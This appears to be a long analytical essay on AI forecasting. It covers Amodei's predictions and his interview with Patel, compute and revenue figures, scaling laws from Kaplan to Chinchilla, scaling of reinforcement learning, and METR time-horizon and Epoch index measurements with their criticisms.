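If thinking takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it a hundred times faster, the project takes about half as long as before. To make the project ten times faster, AI would have to speed up 91% of the work a hundredfold.

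Amodei nevertheless predicts that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. His argument depends largely on running many projects at once. He estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, such as a gene-editing method or a new kind of microscope, and that these discoveries account for more than half of its progress. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a much larger number of brilliant biologists could make ten a year, even if each still took years of work. The potential for parallel work also makes Amodei open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because some experiments have to come after others.

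Amodei's CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool, which he takes as a sign that cleverness was scarce. For much of that time, though, researchers also lacked the DNA sequences that revealed what CRISPR was for, and missing data is on his own list of limits. He has a better answer about clinical trials, which are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which were highly effective, in nine months.

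Critics argue that this picture predicts either too much change or too little. Amodei cites the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the worry that extra intelligence might add very little. This worry is most plausible where progress needs both thinking and physical work. If the number of laboratories stays fixed, each additional genius contributes less, and eventually almost nothing. People who expect much faster change argue that the geniuses would first build better AI. Amodei thinks they probably would, but that limits other than intelligence would reduce the effect. His reply is more convincing for medicine than for software, where many experiments run entirely on computers.

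### Diffusion and the trillions

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy after it exists. Amodei told Patel that it would be "extremely fast, but not instant" for AI. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which any developer can set up easily. Individual programmers and start-ups adopt a product like this many months before a large food company does, because the food company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and somebody has to explain to management why it is worth the money.

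Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee needs months to settle in and may turn out to be a bad choice. An AI could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already worked well. Both explanations are plausible, and giving an AI the same access and instructions as a new employee would separate them. If the AI then does the work, the earlier delay was due to diffusion, and if it doesn't, it lacks part of the second or third property.

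Amodei also said that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. That is a poor test by itself. He has written that many of the social effects could lag the technology by a few years, and he told Patel that the trillions in revenue could conceivably take five years to follow, though he doubted it. With a lag that long, the absence of economic change would not show that the geniuses didn't exist, so it is safer to test the abilities directly.

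Patel's harder question was why Anthropic did not buy far more compute. He said he would gladly spend $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses, who could start their own companies if no bank or drug company wanted to employ them. Amodei answered that a company has to order data centers a year or two ahead, and that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it committed to $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027 and its revenue came to $800 billion. Patel thought this caution would suit someone who expected trillions in revenue in ten years. But even a bet that is likely to succeed can be too dangerous to make if losing it would destroy the company. Amodei's caution shows, as he admits, that his timing could be off by a year or so.

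He did make a checkable prediction in February 2026, when he told Patel that he found it hard to see how there would not be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. In his slow case, the industry's revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, the country of geniuses arrives that year, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. He didn't say whether he meant a full year's revenue or a monthly rate multiplied by twelve, so if the result is close, the prediction could be right by one measure and wrong by the other.

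Early in 2026 the industry was earning about $90 billion a year, by 01.me's rough count. To reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, it would have to grow about 2.3-fold every year. Anthropic has been growing faster than that. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue rose 47% in that quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before. Four quarters of 47% growth would still multiply revenue by 4.7, but a single company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals. The $2 trillion prediction is still plausible, but it depends on growth slowing much less from here.

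According to the same filing, Anthropic had bought too little compute and had to rent extra capacity on short contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. The company blamed this for most of an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that it has now committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

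## How does more compute improve a model?

More compute lets developers train a larger network, show it more text, or both. The loss then falls at a rate that researchers can estimate in advance from smaller training runs, using formulas called power laws.

### What a power law is

In its simplest form, a power law for loss is

L = a × C^(−k)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and k are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The exponent k sets how fast the loss falls. If k is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is 0.89. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

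Taking the logarithm of both sides gives log L = log a − k log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −k. If each axis of a graph spaces factors of ten equally, the measurements fall on that line. Researchers can then fit the line to the results of small training runs and extend it to estimate the loss of a larger one.

A more realistic formula adds a constant floor for the randomness in text, and only the loss above that floor makes a straight line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats such a formula as a "local empirical model" because the slope can change from one range of compute to another.

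### Kaplan's law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured these slopes at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a project Amodei guided. They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the networks' shape, the length of text a network reads at once and the amount of text in each training step. Loss followed a separate power law for model size, data and compute, as long as a shortage of either of the other two wasn't holding the model back.

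The trend held as compute grew by a factor of 100 million, with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%. The formula later fitted to GPT-3 had almost the same exponent, 0.048.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly sized one with 48 narrower layers. This gives only limited support to Amodei's view that clever design matters little, because nearly all the networks used the same basic design, the Transformer.

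Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off, though they noted that it "must flatten out eventually". They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Laboratories largely followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, yet both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, roughly as many as GPT-3.

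### Chinchilla's correction

That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to find the best balance between model size and data. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens (6ND), a larger model has to learn from less text on a fixed budget. In one experiment, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets. At each budget, a middle size had the lowest loss, because the smallest models had too few parameters to make good use of their training text and the largest saw too little text.

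The best model size and the best amount of training data each grew roughly with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore be about three times as large and train on about three times as much text. To test this, the team used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every task. How good a model is evidently depends on more than compute, even when the network's design stays nearly the same.

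Minor technical errors in the earlier study's small-scale experiments led the field to build models several times too large. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to its use of the same schedule for the size of parameter adjustments in every training run, regardless of length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result and traced it to three other causes: how the researchers counted the last layer's compute, how long they warmed up each run, and settings they had not tuned separately for each scale. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the gap to omitting some parameters from the count in small-scale experiments. The explanations differ, but all three teams arrived at Chinchilla's balance.

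### A worked example

DeepMind's formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model. The next term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by having limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with loss in nats per token.

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

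1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

A model with a loss of 1.94 nats gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average over the text. At 1.81 nats, the probability is about 16%. The hundredfold increase in compute adds only about two percentage points, but it halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.25 to 0.12. As Branwen argued, the last small reductions in loss may involve much of what people mean by reasoning.

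Kaplan's law assumes no minimum loss above zero, so it predicts a 21% cut in loss for the same hundredfold increase in compute, while DeepMind's formula predicts only 6%. The two teams used different text, so their losses are not directly comparable. Even so, the gap shows the risk of extending a straight-line trend far beyond the models it was fitted to.

DeepMind's constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. DeepMind's formula fitted these points badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and DeepMind's other two methods supported roughly that figure. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs,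 but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the poor fit came from averaging the errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too soon. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse still. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which bring the best ratio back to about 20. The table compares the losses from the two sets of constants.

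| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself but different losses for larger models. The original constants give the 700-billion-parameter model a loss of 1.81, which is just below the level that no model could reach under the corrected constants. The advice about balancing model size and data is much better supported, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it again.

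Theory is little help in choosing between such fits, and no agreed theory predicts where a trend will bend. Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons to split the loss into a floor and two penalties, but they had to estimate the exponents from data. Mathematical results for much simpler cases suggest exponents of about one half, well above the 0.34 and 0.28 they found. They also noticed a slight curve in their results at the largest scales, which their formula does not capture.

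### Did pre-training hit a wall?

The formula predicts that gains shrink as compute grows. In the table's original fit, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 nats and the next by only 0.06. Critics who said in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall could point to the shrinking gains that Clark conceded, but smaller gains alone don't prove a wall. Scaling would have hit a wall if the loss stayed well above the predicted curve. Outsiders couldn't check for this because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing the losses of their largest models.

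OpenAI broke this silence in 2026 with a graph of how well its models predict computer code that it had kept out of their training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) reproduces the graph, which runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and a further internal model. It shows each model's log-perplexity, another name for loss, before RL. The loss has kept falling with no plateau.

This is the best public evidence that pre-training did not stall after 2024. It is a weaker test of the scaling laws, because the graph plots the models by date rather than compute. OpenAI could have lowered the loss with better data or methods as well as larger training runs. Code is also only one kind of text, and laboratories have worked especially hard on it.

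*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models before training its new one. The company found that its new methods could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Better methods can therefore improve results at every level of compute, in addition to the gains from using more compute.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a similar procedure. The team tested each proposed change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models, because improvements that help a small model often fade as compute grows. It then pre-trained the final model on 30 trillion tokens, over 20 times as many as Chinchilla had. The model uses only about 35 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so it was trained on roughly 860 tokens per active parameter. The team estimates that the best ratio for training such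 a model is only 100 to 200, but deliberately went far beyond it because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run once it has millions of users. Chinchilla's rule doesn't account for this saving because it minimises only the cost of training.

None of these curves shows how useful a model will be. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models with similar pre-training compute can differ widely in how well they reason and follow instructions. Much of that difference comes from later training, including RL.

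### Scaling reinforcement learning

With RL, researchers usually plot a score, such as the percentage of mathematics problems a model solves. Amodei reports that scores on many RL tasks rise steadily with the logarithm of training time. For example, if each tenfold increase in RL compute adds ten percentage points, a model that starts at 40% reaches 50% with ten times the compute and 60% with a hundred times. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

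Four months before Patel remarked that RL had no publicly known scaling law, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had fitted RL results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The curve is almost straight around its middle when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A laboratory whose runs all end in that range will see steady gains and no sign of a ceiling, so its straight-line results are consistent with the S-shaped curve.

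The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the next 50,000. But different training methods had different ceilings on the score, and some that looked best in short runs would have done worse than others in long ones. Calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. This fits Amodei's hypothesis, since his list of what matters had included numerical stability. It also means that no amount of extra compute would have reached 61% with the less precise numbers.

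According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, this curve is far less informative than the laws of pre-training, which let developers predict a large model's loss from much smaller models. The RL curve only predicts the end of a training run from the start of the same run, so a developer has to fit a new one for each starting model. Patel's complaint was therefore fair in substance, since outsiders had no public way to predict how much RL would improve the next generation of models.

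Companies have published more RL results since Amodei gave his account. Meta reported that performance on the training problems rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of RL training, and that performance on unseen problems also improved smoothly. Microsoft AI found the same log-linear pattern over thousands of training steps in mathematics and programming. These results support Amodei's account for verifiable tasks. They provide less evidence about the wide variety of other tasks he mentioned, for which Anthropic has published no comparable curves.

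#### Do the curves flatten?

Gains from RL can level off as compute increases. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The two fits were almost identical over the original range. With more compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that mixed mathematics with programming levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were also more accurate in mathematics than in programming or planning.

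A better starting model can raise the performance ceiling of an RL run. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could control everything a model learned. They pre-trained models on human games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model's loss before RL predicted its score afterwards, and models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. They found a similar link between pre-training and RL in a larger model trained on mathematics.

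Better pre-training makes each hour of reinforcement learning (RL) more productive, so it is misleading to say that pre-training stopped working and RL replaced it. Developers also had a lot of room to increase RL. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used less than 4% as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

Researchers still disagree about whether RL teaches a model new skills or mainly makes it more reliable at using the skills it already has. In the chess experiments, RL did some of each. It strengthened good moves that the model already preferred on easy puzzles, and on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. Cheng and colleagues compared mathematics models before and after RL. The trained model usually solved more problems on its first try, but with 1,024 tries per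 problem, it often solved fewer than the untrained one. RL had made the model more reliable, but it had also lost some rare approaches that occasionally worked.

Outside language models, RL can scale predictably by one measure but not by another. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents in two video games and ranked them with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, closely enough to predict the result of a run with a hundred times as much compute, but the raw game scores did not extrapolate well. In one of the games, the best network size at one point shrank as compute grew, and the researchers doubt that scaling laws exist for every RL task. These results don't refute Amodei's claim, which is about the tasks on which laboratories train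 language models, but each new kind of task needs its own evidence.

### Compute spent while answering

A developer can also use more compute after training, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 openly available models. Accuracy rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute per question, then levels off. This happens early on school arithmetic, because the models soon get nearly everything right, but takes much more compute on contest mathematics and graduate-level science. Since the paper compares different models, each answering in its usual way, part of the rise may come from better models rather than longer reasoning.

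Longer reasoning isn't always better. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised it for taking too long. On contest mathematics, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again and improved further.

Another option is to run many attempts side by side. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

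1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. But more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

On BoxNet, a puzzle task that Cheng and colleagues used, their model solved 9.9% of the puzzles on a single attempt after RL. If every puzzle had been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. It solved only 51%, so its chance of success was close to zero on about half the puzzles. Before RL, the model had solved only 34% with the same number of attempts, so RL helped more than extra attempts could.

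Repeated attempts also require a way to pick out the correct answer, which is easy only for tasks whose answers can be verified. Meta partly avoids this problem by having several agents work on a question together. It reports that this gave better results than letting one agent think for longer, while users waited about as long.

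## Have models' abilities grown as predicted?

Models' abilities have grown faster than the best-known forecast of 2025 predicted, at least in programming. Nobody could have learned this from loss alone, because a model's abilities can jump suddenly while its loss falls smoothly.

### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so a large change in one skill can have little effect on it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns to add, raising the probability it assigns to the right answers from one in a thousand to nearly one. Its loss on each of those tokens falls by about 10 bits, but its average loss falls by only 0.001 bits, which would barely show on a graph.

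Scoring can also make a gradual change look like a jump. On a multiple-choice question, testers usually count the option the model rates most probable as its answer. If the probability of the right answer rises from 24% to 26% and then 28% while the best wrong answer stays at 27%, the model gets the question wrong twice and then right. Long tasks have a similar effect because, as janus pointed out, small gains at each step multiply.

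In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such jumps and called abilities "emergent" if larger models had them and smaller ones didn't. Schaeffer and colleagues replied the following year with their finding that giving partial credit smoothed out the jumps in arithmetic. But a sum with one wrong digit is still useless to an accountant, so the jump matters in practice even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

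Some jumps in ability remain even when tests give partial credit. In 2024, Du and colleagues found that, with such scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their pre-training loss fell below a threshold. Models of different sizes but equal loss got nearly the same scores, provided they shared a design and training text.

Developers now often predict a model's test score in two steps. They first use training compute to estimate how much probability the model will give to the correct answers, then convert that probability into a score using an S-shaped curve. Meta did this for Llama 3. OpenAI had earlier predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with up to a thousand times less compute. The method requires some smaller models that already score above chance, so it works poorly for abilities that no existing model has.

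### How METR measures a time horizon

Most tests are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones pass nearly all of them. METR wanted one scale for weak and strong models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built it in four steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
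2. They paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without such times, researchers estimated the length.
3. They gave each model about eight attempts at every task and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a curve of success against task length and found the length at which it crosses 50%. That length is the model's time horizon.

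The curve has a simple form. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, then

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, a half-hour task has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success. An eight-hour task has odds of 1 to 4, or 20%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

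Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

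### From one hour to 27

The old task set soon had too few hard tasks to test the best models. In January, METR (2026) released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The new set gave a doubling time since 2019 of about 196 days, the same as the old set gave by then, but the new estimate reused the old measurements for models from before 2023. For the period since 2023, the new set gave 131 days and the old one 165.

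Part of that difference came from revised estimates of the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the measured pace depends somewhat on which tasks it chooses.

The new set of tasks was adequate for only a few months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. It had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the limits of its abilities. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to make. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,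 calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

METR published results on harder tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the update also included more open-ended work and that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment.

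The seven-month trend would have predicted a much shorter horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and three seven-month doublings would have brought the best models to about eight hours by November 2026. The two measurements used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but Time Horizon 1.1 had already pointed to a faster pace.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came much closer. In January 2026, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called these forecasts much too conservative. She seems to have changed her mind because of one very noisy measurement, and the January median now looks about right, at least for public models.

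### How reliable are the estimates?

The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon and so changes the height of the trend more than its slope. In March, METR (2026) published an analysis of how much its choices mattered. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, independently repeated part of the work and also counted people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The last row of the table comes from that check, and the others come from METR.

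| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Different selection of tasks | Often up to twice as long or half as long |
| Another reasonable curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for others |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |
| Correction for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
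| Failed human attempts included | 28–47% longer |

In one of METR's checks, the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Strangely, this lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while nearly doubling its 80% horizon to over two hours. METR's curve gives almost no chance of failure at a very easy task, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and move its 50% point towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

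In ErnestScribbler's check, no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The check did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that a steady trend follows almost automatically from the assumed curve, because any new model that solves one more task will land a little further along it. But the doubling time depends on how many months pass before a model solves the next task, which the curve doesn't determine.

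### When would the horizon reach a working month?

Going from 27 hours to 167 requires log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about nine and a half months, until early September 2027. At the older pace of seven months, it would take about 18 months, until roughly June 2028.

If the true horizon is now half or double the estimate (13.5 or 54 hours), the date moves by only 3.6 months, the time one doubling takes. The required success rate matters more. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it is now 5.4 hours and needs about five doublings, or 18 months, to reach a working month.

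The extrapolation could fail if the pace of progress changes. Progress could slow, because some of the recent speed may have come from a rapid expansion of RL, which began from a small base and can't grow that fast for long. It could also accelerate, and the data up to early 2026 could not show which was more likely. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the data equally well. Steady exponential growth would bring the horizon to 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while a curve that bends upwards could bring it there as early as July 2028.

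The tasks may also stop representing real work as they get longer. Projects that take a person a month usually involve colleagues and changing instructions. In January 2026, METR's tasks were all self-contained, and none involved talking to anyone. A model with a 167-hour horizon on such tasks might therefore be unable to do a month of somebody's job.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI measures progress in a different way. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one number for each model. The formula is

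expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A fitting program finds the values that best match all the published scores. If a is 0.1, for example, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model 10 points better scores 73%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that took both.

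This is nearly the same curve as METR's, but it bases difficulty on AI models' scores rather than on the time people need. The index avoids the errors in METR's human times, and it also shows faster progress. Its growth rate roughly doubled in early 2024. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's models' scores on the index have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

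Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures of ability, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked. On WeirdML V2, which gave models no external tools, progress continued without clearly accelerating, though there was too little early data to rule out an acceleration. Overall ability may therefore have sped up less than the index did.

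Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has even steps. A rise from 140 to 150 points on the index may not be as large an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, and a different choice of benchmarks could give a different answer.

### The main criticisms

The time a task takes humans has a similar problem as a measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

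Models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and o1, at about 40, so some of their apparent progress in 2023 and 2024 was due to how easy that stretch was. This doesn't explain the progress from o1 to Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, because all of it lies beyond the easy stretch. That step took 14 months, a doubling every three and a half months.

#### Who set the human times?

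The writer Nathan Witkin thinks the whole graph should be discarded. In *Against the METR graph*, he objects that METR found its testers mainly through its staff's contacts, recorded only about three successful times per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. METR also paid bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on a task got the main one. On some of METR's internal programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

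METR accepts that its times describe a capable newcomer, not an expert on the project. In a reply to critics, METR (2026) adds that the long-run slope matters more than any single horizon, and that the tasks range so widely in length that even large timing errors would barely change the slope. Witkin answers that the errors may grow with task length. Experts might finish the long tasks much sooner but save little time on short ones, which would make progress slower than the graph suggests. METR concedes part of this in its reply, since one of its researchers had pointed out that errors in the untimed long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025. This is a good reason to distrust the exact doubling time, but only a very large error could make a plateau look like growth from seconds to many hours.

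Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the answers in training. METR counts about 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 as public. Removing them changes most models' horizons little but lowers Opus 4.6's a lot. METR asked Anthropic about that drop, and Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

#### Are the tasks realistic?

METR's original tasks have clear goals, automatic scoring and little penalty for a single mistake. When Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for "messiness", no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin considers a more honest headline result. METR responds that scores on the messier half rose at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. This supports the trend, but it doesn't show that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day's work. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half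 of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic checks.

Models also do less well in studies of real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead the ECI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are estimates based on ECI scores, not METR's measurements, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by that alone.

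#### Is it only software?

METR has applied its method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The other fields METR studied showed similar exponential growth, so they differed mainly in how long the horizons were.

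### Does lower loss bring broad ability?

The record before late 2024 supports the claim fairly directly. Developers relied mainly on pre-training, and as loss fell, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 4 minutes for GPT-4. Since o1, developers have also trained models with large amounts of RL. METR and Epoch AI plot ability against time, not loss, so their graphs can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of RL. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with lower loss gained more from RL, which suggests that the two work together.

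The ability claim has held up so far, because progress has reached every field that METR examined. But progress has been very uneven, and fastest where software can check the answer. A forecaster can reasonably expect the next model to be better at most things, but can't tell from the model's loss whether it will be good enough to do a particular job.

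## How much of the progress came from compute, and can compute keep growing?

Compute and better methods both drove progress in AI, but nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, because some of the best methods save little compute until a laboratory has a great deal of it. AI systems have probably also begun to speed up the search for better methods. Compute should keep growing for several years, though current figures for money and electricity don't support the pace that Amodei described in February 2026.

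### How researchers measure better methods

Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. A method that reaches a given loss with a third of the compute has a compute multiplier of 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two factors in a single measure:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

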